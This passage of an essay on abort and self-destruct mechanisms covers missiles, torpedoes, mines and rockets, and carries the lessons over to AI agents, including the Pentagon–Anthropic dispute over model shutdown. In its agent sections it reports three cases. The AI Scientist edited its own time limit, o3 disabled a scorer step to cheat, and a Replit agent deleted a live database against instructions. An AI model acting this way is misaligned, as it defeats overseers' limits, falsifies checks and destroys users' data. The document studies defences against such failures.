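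Nearly twenty years later, Frankel found no system that the US government had deployed to do this to a missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors, questioned former senior officials, and found no official study of the idea either. The government's summary of the treaty omitted the promise.

Article 2 requires every effort, which leaves a government with no destruct link room to argue that it has made every effort available to it. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, described the obligation in 1980 as one to make every feasible effort to prevent a nuclear war by accident. It is hard to call a destruct link for armed missiles unfeasible when the Air Force fits destruct equipment to test missiles, and SAC objected to the link because it considered it unwise.

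Others have since revived the proposal. In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn suggested that the United States, Russia and other countries fit their nuclear missiles with devices that would let the owner destroy them after an unauthorized launch, for example by a renegade colonel. According to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, Nunn expected this to be cheaper and more effective against such launches than missile defence.

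John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, want Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, to have an abort link. Under their plan, the missile could receive signals but not send them, and crews could load new codes just before launch, which would make any list stolen earlier useless. The abort order would have to arrive before the warhead re-entered the atmosphere, because hot gas blocks radio signals during re-entry until the last few seconds. They argue that officials have greatly underestimated how well engineers can now protect such a link. They may be right about protection against outsiders, but better encryption does little against an insider who has the current codes. They also acknowledge that the plan assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

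Much less is publicly known about Soviet and Russian missiles. Blair writes that Soviet leaders kept control of launch decisions and later built a "dead hand", a system to automate retaliation, but this doesn't show whether Moscow can destroy its own missiles after launch. In September 1986 a Soviet missile flew far off course and landed in China, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. If it carried a destruct device, either the device failed or nobody used it.

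India seems to have made a different choice from the United States. The Federation of American Scientists reports that India's nuclear-armed missiles have a self-destruct mechanism, but does not say how it is triggered. The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, apparently has none. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, so Power's objection would have mattered much less for it than for the nuclear-armed missiles.

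### The BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, into Pakistan. Inspectors were auditing the unit at the time. Indian defence sources said that someone would have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter the launch codes to fire it.

Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, 104 kilometres inside India, flying south-west at more than twice the speed of sound. It then turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It damaged property but hurt nobody. Several airliners were flying close to its path. India disputes part of the track and says the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala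 the more likely launch site because India has a known BrahMos base there.

The missile had no means of abort, so the officers could not stop it after launch. A destruct command might have helped if someone at the base had held it. By Pakistan's account, which begins after launch, the missile crossed the border three minutes after detection. That is very little time to find a minister in New Delhi, explain the mistake and get a decision. Giving the command to the people who had just fired the missile would also have been unwise, so Frankel's separation of launch and destruct would have required another officer at the base.

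Pakistani officials said India also didn't use its military hotlines to warn them, which would have needed no new equipment. Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. India took two days to confirm the launch. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, points to a 2005 agreement that requires each country to notify the other of missile tests, but it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an accidental launch of a cruise missile.

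The Defence Ministry at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August a court of inquiry found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022). The finding may well be right, but India had a reason to prefer it. The Federation of American Scientists observes that India had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and that a fault in the missile would have hurt exports.

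### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense made an argument about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that resembles Power's. The department feared the model's supplier, whereas Power had feared an enemy who stole the means of disabling a weapon.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. When it refused, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain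 risk, which shut it out of sensitive military systems.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

Anthropic could not do this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the military's systems. Anthropic also can't see what users ask the model. The military version has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Updating the model requires replacing all of it, and the Pentagon tests each new model first. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce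 them.

The closest thing to a supplier's veto in the court record is a requirement that Michael described. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. This would have given Anthropic a say before an operation, but no way to stop Claude during one.

Anthropic could, however, shut off the models it hosted for the public. Three months after Hegseth's designation, another part of the same government ordered it to shut off Fable 5. So officials treated a supplier's power to shut off a model as a danger when the company might use it against them, but as a safety measure when they could direct it.

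Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and they relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. This did not persuade Lin, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract.

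On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This fear covers more than a remote switch, since a model can also refuse a task because of its training, without any outside signal. Deleting the supplier's access would not prevent that.

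The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that it does not. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the judgment that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology industry association, had backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had meant the law for saboteurs who act by deception. She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

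Henderson's point matters for anyone who wants suppliers to keep an abort channel, because if the ruling stands, an AI company that sells to the armed forces has a strong commercial reason to give up any say over its model after delivery. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting this, since a commander can't plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw. Frankel's rule would also give the power to stop a system to whoever has authority to use it. But then nobody outside the military could stop reckless or illegal use, the kind Anthropic had wanted its two limits to prevent.

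Power's objection is weaker for most AI agents than for missiles. If an intruder shuts down an agent that writes software, the owner may lose an afternoon's work but can restart the agent, while a missile destroyed in flight is lost. For most agents, the danger of a false stop is a better reason to protect the shutdown controls than to leave them out. Some of Frankel's precautions would also work for agents. A provider could keep separate keys for each customer and require several people to approve a shutdown that affects all customers. The objection is stronger for an agent that helps run air defences, because an enemy could choose when to stop it.

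In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need to manage AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its later ruling on the appeal may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Morse expects them to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of mid-November the court had not decided whether to do so, and the designation remained in force.

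## Limits set before launch: torpedoes, mines and timers

A timer or cut-off switch inside a weapon avoids General Power's objection to destruct links, because there is no code for a spy to sell. American torpedoes of the Second World War had some such limits, including one that kept the warhead safe at the start of the run. But torpedoes fired from submarines had nothing to stop them if they turned round, and at least one sank the submarine that had fired it.

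### How a gyroscope steered a torpedo

A gyroscope is a heavy wheel spinning inside pivoted rings. While it spins, its axle keeps pointing the same way even if the torpedo around it turns. When the torpedo's nose swings off course, the angle between torpedo and axle changes. This opens a valve or closes an electrical contact, which moves the rudder to bring the nose back. In the electric Mark 18, according to the U.S. Navy's *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, compressed air spun the wheel up and then shut off, leaving the wheel to turn under its own momentum.

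The gyroscope also let a submarine fire at a ship that was not straight ahead. A Navy pamphlet of June 1944, reproduced in Lone Sentry's *Torpedo Data Computer*, explains that the torpedo ran straight for a set distance and then turned on a circle of fixed radius. The gyroscope setting determined how far it turned before it straightened out.

If the gyroscope's wheel toppled or stuck, or the rudder jammed, nothing stopped the torpedo from turning. In *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, a patent filed in 1916, the inventor Elmer Sperry warned that such a torpedo was "liable to turn through a complete circle and strike the ship" that had fired it.

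### Tullibee and Tang

USS Tullibee reached its patrol area north of Palau, in the western Pacific, on 25 March 1944. The next night it found a convoy on radar and made several runs at a large transport, but squalls hid the ship, and the escorts dropped 15 to 20 depth charges. Tullibee closed to 3,000 yards and fired two torpedoes from the bow. A minute or two later an explosion shook the submarine. The only survivor, a gunner's mate named Kuykendall, had been on the bridge and found himself in the water.

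According to the Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)*, Kuykendall was sure that one of the torpedoes had come back, because the crew had known the range and bearing of the escorts. His captors told him that the transport had sunk, so the other torpedo probably hit it. This explanation depends on one man's reasoning, but nobody has offered a better one. The naval historian Cox (2017) accepts Kuykendall's explanation in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* and adds that the type of torpedo is unknown.

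The evidence about USS Tang is much better, because men on the bridge watched the torpedo turn. On the night of 24 October 1944 (Cox gives the date as the 25th), Tang had two torpedoes left to finish off a crippled transport in the Formosa Strait. The crew withdrew 10,000 yards and spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. They pulled the torpedoes partly out of their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and saw that the steering moved freely. Tang then crept back to within about 900 yards and fired them, set to run straight ahead.

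The first torpedo ran straight. The second veered left as soon as it was fired and broke the surface, and the crew could follow its glowing wake through half a circle. Tang went to emergency speed and began to turn out of its path, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Nine of the 87 men aboard survived. The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report based largely on the survivors' accounts, concludes that the manoeuvre only moved the hit further aft. The inspection an hour earlier had not found the fault, and its exact nature is unknown because nobody could examine the torpedo afterwards.

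A third submarine, USS Grunion, may also have been lost to its own torpedo, off Kiska in the Aleutians in 1942. The wreck was found in 2006, and the National Park Service cites an interpretation of video footage of it which suggests that the last torpedo Grunion fired ran in a circle.

Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019) reports thirty or more documented circular runs. This popular site gets the date of Tullibee's loss wrong, so the figure is only a rough guide. American submarines fired nearly 15,000 torpedoes during the war, so thirty circular runs would be about one in 500. The true rate was probably higher, because a submerged crew could easily miss a torpedo that circled past them, and a crew killed by one could not report it.

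### Twenty seconds

The damage report gives the Mark 18's speed as about 29 knots, or 16.3 yards a second. Together with the 20 seconds, this gives an estimate of the circle:

16.3 yards a second × 20 seconds ≈ 330 yards round

330 yards ÷ π ≈ 105 yards across

The real circle was probably a little smaller, since a torpedo needs a moment to reach full speed and slows in a hard turn. It was still about 104 yards wide, the length of Tang.

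If the torpedo returned to the point where it had left the bow, Tang's last 36 yards would still have been in its path, because at about six knots the submarine would have moved only some 68 yards in 20 seconds. To clear that point in time, Tang would have had to average just over nine knots from the moment of firing. The crew reacted almost at once, but a 1,500-ton submarine gathers speed slowly. A Mark 14 torpedo, at its high setting of 46 knots, would have completed the same circle in under 13 seconds.

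The torpedo had one limit meant to protect the crew. A small propeller in the warhead, turned by the water flowing past, armed the exploder only after the torpedo had run about 200 yards, which took 12 seconds. On a straight course, the torpedo would then be 200 yards from the submarine. But if it circled back, it would be armed when it reached the submarine unless the circle was less than about 64 yards across. Tang's torpedo had run about 330 yards when it hit, and had been armed for eight seconds.

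### Why submarines had no protection

The Navy could have had a cut-off long before 1944, because Sperry's 1916 patent described one. No record of a decision to leave it out of the Mark 14 or the Mark 18 is well known. Most likely, the Navy first neglected the problem and then had more urgent ones to fix. Cox writes that before the war the Navy did not test any production torpedo against an actual target. Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and factories could not make nearly enough of them. Once the fighting began, the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep, exploded early, or hit its target and failed to explode. Captains met those faults repeatedly, but few ever saw a torpedo circle. According to Cox, the Navy never completely solved the Mark 14's circling.

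Designers fitted protection where the danger was obvious. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* records anti-circular-run devices on some of the new torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. Such a torpedo could home in on the submarine that fired it even when every part worked.

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a Navy textbook, gives little support to the common account that the Mark 15, the torpedo that destroyers fired, had a device against circling that the submarine service never got. The textbook describes the Mark 15 first and then how other torpedoes differ from it. For the Mark 14, the submarine torpedo, it mentions the shorter body, the warhead, the engine and the speed settings, but no missing safety device. It also describes the steering mechanisms of all the non-homing torpedoes as "similar, if not exactly the same". The textbook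 dates from the 1950s, so it could describe a Mark 14 that had gained protection after the war, but the account still needs better evidence than has so far appeared.

### A switch that measures the turn

The Tang report notes that the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons, was developing an anti-circular-run device to prevent another such loss. The Mark 37, the standard American submarine-launched anti-submarine torpedo of the 1960s, had one. The U.S. Navy's *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, the specification for the torpedo's steering gyroscope, describes how it works. If the torpedo turns between 165 and 175 degrees from its firing course in either direction, so that it is heading almost straight back, a pair of contacts closes and the torpedo shuts off.

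A torpedo on Tang's circle would turn through 170 degrees in about nine and a half seconds. It would have run about 155 yards, some 45 yards short of the distance at which the warhead armed, and would be about as far from its starting point as the circle would take it. It would then coast and sink.

The Mark 37 must be able to turn freely once it starts searching, because its target submarine may double back. An electrical signal therefore withdraws the contacts when the search begins. After that, the device no longer protects the crew, who depend on the distance the torpedo has already covered and on the homing system's other safety features.

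Another weakness of the contacts is that they sit inside the steering gyroscope. If the rudder jams, the gyroscope still points the right way, so the contacts register the turn and the torpedo stops. But if the gyroscope drifts, the torpedo turns with it and the angle between them hardly changes, so the contacts do not register the turn and the torpedo keeps running.

Sperry's older design dealt with this by adding a second gyroscope that took no part in the steering. If the torpedo turned too far relative to this gyroscope, an electrical circuit broke. An electromagnet in that circuit held the engine's throttle open against a spring, so when the current stopped, the spring closed the throttle. As a further advantage, a broken wire also stopped the torpedo.

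Even these two gyroscopes drew current from the same set of windings in one generator, while a second set powered the throttle magnet. If only the first set failed, both wheels would run down and the throttle would stay open. *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes* also describes a delay that prevents the cut-off until the engine has made a set number of revolutions, so that it does not interrupt a planned turn. Too long a delay would have left the crew exposed during the seconds that mattered on Tang.

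Other inventors tried to prevent circling or to detect it from the submarine. *Steering mechanism for torpedoes*, a patent filed in 1903, describes steering gear that keeps the torpedo on a roughly straight course if the gyroscope's control fails. A much later patent, *Torpedo safety system*, describes a way to track the torpedo from the submarine. Underwater microphones on the hull pick up replies from a transmitter in the torpedo, and a computer uses their timing to work out the torpedo's position. If the torpedo heads for its own submarine, a coded sound turns it away. If it keeps coming, a magnetic field around the hull disables the detonator until the torpedo has passed.

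This later system measures the distance between the torpedo and the crew, which the wartime arming propeller did not. It also relies on equipment that a steering fault cannot affect, although a torpedo with a jammed rudder could not carry out the order to turn away. According to the patent, the main problem with earlier safety systems is that they keep the torpedo from searching anywhere near the submarine that fired it. A crew that suddenly discovers an enemy close by may then have a torpedo that will not search for it.

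### Becoming harmless after a miss

Some limits protect people outside the battle. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". A torpedo can meet this rule by sinking at the end of its run. The convention also requires a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour of the people who laid it losing control of it, and a moored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.

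The rule would not have helped Tang. The Mark 18 had a range of about 4,000 yards, so a torpedo on that circle could have gone round about twelve times in four minutes before its battery ran down. It would then have sunk, in keeping with the convention.

Land mines stay dangerous for much longer, and the rules for them are more exact. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, called self-deactivation, which disables it when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

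Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines. Up to 1,000 may still be lying there after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120. If exactly 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only one of every hundred of those. The back-up is easier to make reliable than the self-destruct because a battery runs down without needing a trigger at the right moment. But this calculation holds only if the same fault does not disable both. A dead battery also prevents an electrical self-destruct from firing, which leaves the mine in the ground with its explosive intact.

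The protocol is looser about anti-vehicle mines. Armies that scatter them from a distance must fit a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

### Failure rates in tests and in war

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon said one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12 mines. According to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, a contractor clearing just one sector of Kuwait reported finding nearly 2,000 left.

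The contractor's count shows that the self-destruct failed far more often than the Pentagon had said. It doesn't show that the back-up failed too, because many of those mines probably had dead batteries and could no longer be triggered as designed. Clearance crews still have to treat any unexploded mine as live, whatever the state of its battery.

The Israeli M85, a small bomb that artillery shells scatter by the dozen, gave a similar result in southern Lebanon in 2006. Its self-destruct mechanism should set it off shortly after it lands if the main fuze fails. Sellers and armies had quoted failure rates of around 1 per cent or less. King, Dullum and Østern examined strike sites in Lebanon and put the rate there at about 10 per cent (*M85*, 2007).

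The M85's self-destruct has the same weakness as the Mark 37's contacts: it depends on the fuze it is supposed to back up. If the fuze doesn't arm on the way down, the self-destruct never starts. Tests can hide this because they tend to use well-kept stock fired onto hard, open ground, while an army at war fires whatever it has into orchards and soft soil. This difference between tests and combat mattered in the negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty does not exempt a weapon merely because it has a self-destruct.

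On 15 November 2022 a missile hit a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine, and killed two men. Russia was firing scores of missiles at Ukraine that day. Poland and NATO concluded that this one was probably a Soviet-designed S-300 interceptor that Ukraine had fired in its own defence, though Ukraine denied it. Such interceptors have a self-destruct mechanism that should destroy them in the air if they miss. If the Polish account is right, the mechanism failed or never triggered. One accident isn't enough to estimate how often that happens, but people on the ground depend on the mechanism whenever an interceptor misses.

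### Caps on AI agents

The operator of an AI agent can set similar limits before a task begins. The program around the model can track the agent's running time, steps and spending, and end the task when any of these reaches its cap. The operator can also limit which files, accounts and tools the agent may use. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, recommends timeouts, quotas and rate limits in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, partly because an attacker can otherwise run up an enormous bill. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, including by restricting the tools and systems it can reach.

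A cap on an AI agent, like the cut-off in a torpedo, should not depend on the thing it limits. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported on The AI Scientist, its agent for automating research. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the agent sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It could do this because the limit was in a file it had permission to change.

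Measurements need the same protection. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a task to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program properly. A spending cap would fail in the same way if the agent kept its own spending records.

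OWASP likewise advises that the system receiving a request should check whether the agent is allowed to make it, rather than relying on the model to decide. A bank that limits transfers from the agent's account to £200 will refuse a larger one regardless of the model's reasoning or any instructions planted on a malicious web page.

A cap outside the agent can still fail if usage is counted badly. Suppose an agent has £100 to spend, has used £95, and has ten sub-agents working at once. Each checks the balance, finds £5 left and spends it, bringing the total to £145. The program can prevent this by reserving the money before each purchase and releasing whatever the sub-agent does not use. Caps on steps have the same problem. If an agent has a cap of 50 steps and can start ten sub-agents with 50 each, the whole task may take 550. Even when usage is counted correctly, a cap may not stop everything.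 Khan saw actions take effect after a reported timeout.

The designer has to decide whether the agent may continue if the counting program crashes or loses its connection. Sperry's spring-loaded throttle suggests that it is safer to make each action wait for the program's approval, so that the agent stops if no approval arrives. A permission that expires unless someone renews it works on the same principle.

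### Harm within the limits

The usual caps catch different failures:

| Cap | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An agent stuck in a loop or working far longer than expected | Damage done in the first minute, and jobs scheduled for later |
| Steps | Endless retries | One destructive command |
| Spending | A runaway bill | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting a file |
| Scope | Any use of a tool or account that is not on the list | Misuse of those that are |

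In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but it still had the access it needed to delete the data. A limit on scope would have prevented this, but no sensible cap on time, steps or money would have, because the deletion takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Replit's chief executive afterwards promised such a limit, an automatic separation between the development database and the live one.

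Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested limits on scope more systematically. Their system checks each tool call against written rules, which can restrict both the tool and the details of the request. A rule might allow payments only to people the user has paid before. They tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages. The rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

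Rules like these depend on someone knowing in advance what the task will require. An agent that pays a company's invoices must be able to pay new suppliers, and a forged invoice from a supposed new supplier may satisfy every rule. A low cap on each payment would reduce the loss, though the forger can send several invoices. Even with a daily cap on total payments, the company could lose up to that amount every day until somebody noticed.

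A fixed step or time cap also allows an agent to do more as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent that could once fix only a small bug in an hour may now be able to rebuild a whole program or break into one in that time. Operators therefore need to test the cap again when they change models.

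Tight caps also do harm when they cut off useful work. A torpedo can simply sink when it shuts off, but an agent that moves customer records between two databases may reach its last permitted step after deleting the old copies and before checking the new ones. The operator can reduce this danger by having the agent finish and verify each batch before starting the next, and by reserving enough steps to undo the current batch.

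## How command destruct works and how it has failed

Command destruct lets an officer respond to a failure that no preset limit would catch, but the order has to pass through a chain of equipment, some of it aboard a vehicle that may already be failing. In December 1956 an American cruise missile flew off towards Brazil while station after station sent the destruct signal. The emergency battery in the missile's destruct system never came into use.

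### From the radar to the explosive

The officer first has to know where the vehicle is. If the only position data came from the vehicle's own guidance system, a fault in that system could send the vehicle off course while the display showed nothing wrong. Ranges therefore use at least two independent sources, such as a ground radar and a satellite-navigation unit separate from the guidance system. Software plots the track against limits planners drew beforehand and predicts where the wreckage would land if the flight ended at that moment.

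A ground transmitter sends the destruct command. The transmitter needs a backup, and the two should not share a cable or power supply, so that a single fault can't disable both. A long flight also needs several ground stations, because the signal travels in roughly straight lines and the vehicle soon drops below the horizon.

A code keeps stray radio signals and intruders from setting off the charges. Simpler systems use combinations of audio tones, while more secure ones use a secret code that crews load before launch. Officers normally send two commands. The first arms the system and, on many liquid-fuelled rockets, shuts down the engines. The second fires the charges. The destruct radio link has to be separate from the link that steers the vehicle, or a single fault could both cause the emergency and block the destruct commands.

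Two receivers on board stay on throughout the flight, with antennas placed to pick up the signal even if the vehicle tumbles. Each receiver has its own battery, which powers none of the vehicle's other systems. Crews switch the receivers to these batteries and check them before launch, so the power source doesn't have to change in flight. The logic that recognises the command and sends current to the detonators must also work without the flight computer, because that computer's failure may be the reason for ending the flight.

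The charges are usually strips of explosive in a shaped metal sheath. They cut open the tanks of a liquid-fuelled rocket or the casing of a solid-fuel motor, so that thrust collapses and the fuel scatters high above the ground. Any stage that could fly or burn by itself needs its own charges, and these must not depend on a cable through a stage that may already have broken away.

American range rules require the destruct system to work 999 times in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take about 2,995 successful terminations in a row, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is about 0.05. That would be too expensive, so engineers test the parts separately and duplicate them.

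Duplication helps only if the duplicates fail separately. Suppose each of two receivers fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are unrelated, both receivers fail together once in a million flights. But if both draw power through one connection that also fails once in 1,000 flights, the chance that neither works is:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001001

The system now fails about once in 1,000 flights, a thousand times as often as you would expect from the two receivers alone. A third receiver on the same connection would hardly help.

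### The Snark flight of 5 December 1956

Northrop's Snark, a pilotless jet weighing 48,000 pounds, was America's first long-range cruise missile. Northrop recovered none of the eleven "recoverable" Snarks it launched in 1954 and 1955, and workers at Cape Canaveral talked of "Snark-infested waters", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004). By late 1956, the first three flights to test a new guidance system had turned round over Grand Turk Island and come back, and one of those missiles had landed on a runway.

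The fourth Snark took off on 5 December, bound for the area around Puerto Rico and back. Radar showed it drifting eight miles to the right for every hundred it flew. Then it stopped responding to commands to correct its course. When it reached Mayaguana in the Bahamas, controllers told the range safety officer there to end the flight. The destruct signals had no effect, and the missile flew on into the Caribbean.

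Controllers alerted the stations further along the range, in Grand Turk, the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico and St Lucia. All but the Dominican station found the missile on radar, but commands still had no effect. The Air Force asked its Ramey base in Puerto Rico to send up fighters, but they took off too late to catch the Snark. Officials warned the State Department that the missile might crash anywhere south of Puerto Rico.

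Staff on St Lucia had the last chance to destroy the Snark. They later told a visitor that four of them had marched round the safety console in a conga line, each stopping to try the destruct signals, though they may have exaggerated. The missile was last seen off the coast of Venezuela, heading south-east towards the Amazon.

Nobody seems to know where the missile came down. According to one report, a farmer found it in Brazil in the early 1980s. According to another, hunters found it in the state of Maranhão, about 2,800 miles from Cape Canaveral. J. P. Anderson, a former contractor on the range who wrote the magazine's account, estimates that the fuel would have lasted only about 2,450 miles, enough to reach Amapá, a nearer Brazilian state on the border with French Guiana.

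The Air Force's analysis blamed the missile's main power supply, whose voltage had fallen too low to switch the destruct system to the emergency battery. The battery may still have been charged when the Snark disappeared, but the system could not switch to it without power from the main supply.

Low voltage might also explain why the missile had stopped responding to steering commands, though Anderson doesn't connect the two. If it does, a single fault sent the Snark off course and disabled the means of stopping it. The extra stations could not help because they only duplicated ground transmitters, and the fault was on board the missile.

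Later Snarks had a second power bus, a separate set of conductors carrying electricity through the missile. Another solution, modeled on Sperry's torpedo throttle, would be to have the main supply hold the battery switch open against a spring, which would connect the battery when the voltage fell. Modern crews avoid the problem by switching to battery power before launch.

The Snark continued to stray off course even with the second bus. Cleary's *The 6555th*, an official history of the unit that tested missiles at the Cape, reports that a review in late 1959 put the missile's chance of hitting the target area, once airborne, at one in six.

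### Palmdale, Polaris and Starship

Fighters that reached the Snark in time might still have failed to shoot it down. On 16 August of the same year, the Navy launched an old Hellcat fighter, converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu in California. It was supposed to fly out over the Pacific, but it did not respond to its radio commands and made a climbing turn towards Los Angeles, according to *The Battle of Palmdale* by the X-Hunters, a group that searches for the crash sites of experimental aircraft.

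The Air Force sent up two F-89D Scorpion interceptors. According to the X-Hunters, each carried 104 rockets, 52 in a pod on each wingtip, and no cannon. The system for aiming and firing the rockets malfunctioned in both aircraft, so the crews aimed by eye. They fired all 208 rockets and missed. The drone eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale.

The rockets did more damage than the drone. Amusing Planet's *The Battle of Palmdale* (2024) recounts that the mechanism meant to disarm rockets that missed and slowed down also failed, and that exploding rockets started brush fires. The next day's Los Angeles Times, quoted by Cougar News, reported that residents had "found themselves under rocket bombardment".

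The interceptors were an independent backup to the drone's radio because they shared no equipment with it. But both aircraft relied on the same type of fire-control system, so the second added much less protection than it seemed to.

Command destruct failed later in the chain with the first Polaris launched from Cape Canaveral, a test version of the Navy's submarine missile. On 24 September 1958 the missile rose about half a mile and went out of control because of a programming error, according to Florida Media Now's *Space History*. One witness saw it turn towards the mainland. The range safety officer sent the destruct order, but the second stage survived and crashed in the Banana River near a trailer park, throwing up a lot of mud. Another witness said it landed about 200 yards from shore.

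It is unclear why the second stage survived. Its charges may not have fired, or may have fired without doing enough damage. The order had clearly reached the missile, so a more powerful transmitter or a better code would not have helped the people in the trailer park.

Even when every charge fires, the vehicle may not break up at once. SpaceX launched its first full Starship from Texas on 20 April 2023. The rocket lost engines, then its steering, and began to tumble. Its self-destruct system then set off explosive charges like those in a command destruct. SpaceX later reported that all the detonators had fired as expected. The vehicle still stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by the estimate of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive.

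The explosives had not opened the tanks enough for the structure to fail promptly. SpaceX strengthened the system and retested it before the second flight, in November 2023. On that flight, the system destroyed the upper stage. A check of the detonators alone would have recorded the April termination as a success.

### The charges on the Space Shuttle's tank

NASA, by contrast, removed some of the Space Shuttle's explosives. The large external tank, which fed the orbiter's main engines, originally carried cutting charges on both its oxygen and hydrogen sections. According to *Space Transportation System*, a history of the vehicle, NASA left them off from tank number 80 onwards. The first flight without them was STS-79, in 1996. The two solid-fuel boosters still carried explosive charges.

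Removing the charges made the tank slightly lighter, but the evidence doesn't establish that they were removed to save weight. Each pound off the tank allowed roughly another pound of payload. NASA describes the saving as small, though, and part of it came from removing heat-resistant material where the charges had been. By comparison, leaving off the tank's white paint had saved about 600 pounds, and a new aluminium-lithium design saved 7,500 pounds in 1998.

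NASA's account of the change gives no safety reasoning either. A plausible argument for it is that the boosters posed the greater danger. They supplied most of the thrust at lift-off, nobody could shut them down, and they kept flying without the tank after Challenger broke up. The tank had no engines, and removing its explosives eliminated one way the crew could be killed by accident.

There was also a case for keeping the tank's charges. Engineers had earlier analysed a design with charges only on the boosters and found it marginally effective at breaking up the tank and dispersing its fuel during the first 50 seconds, when a Shuttle was closest to people on the ground. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had also listed the range safety system's performance among its concerns. To justify removing the tank's charges, NASA would have needed to show that the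 booster charges could do this alone, or that the remaining risk was small enough to accept.

### Agent software that reports a stop too early

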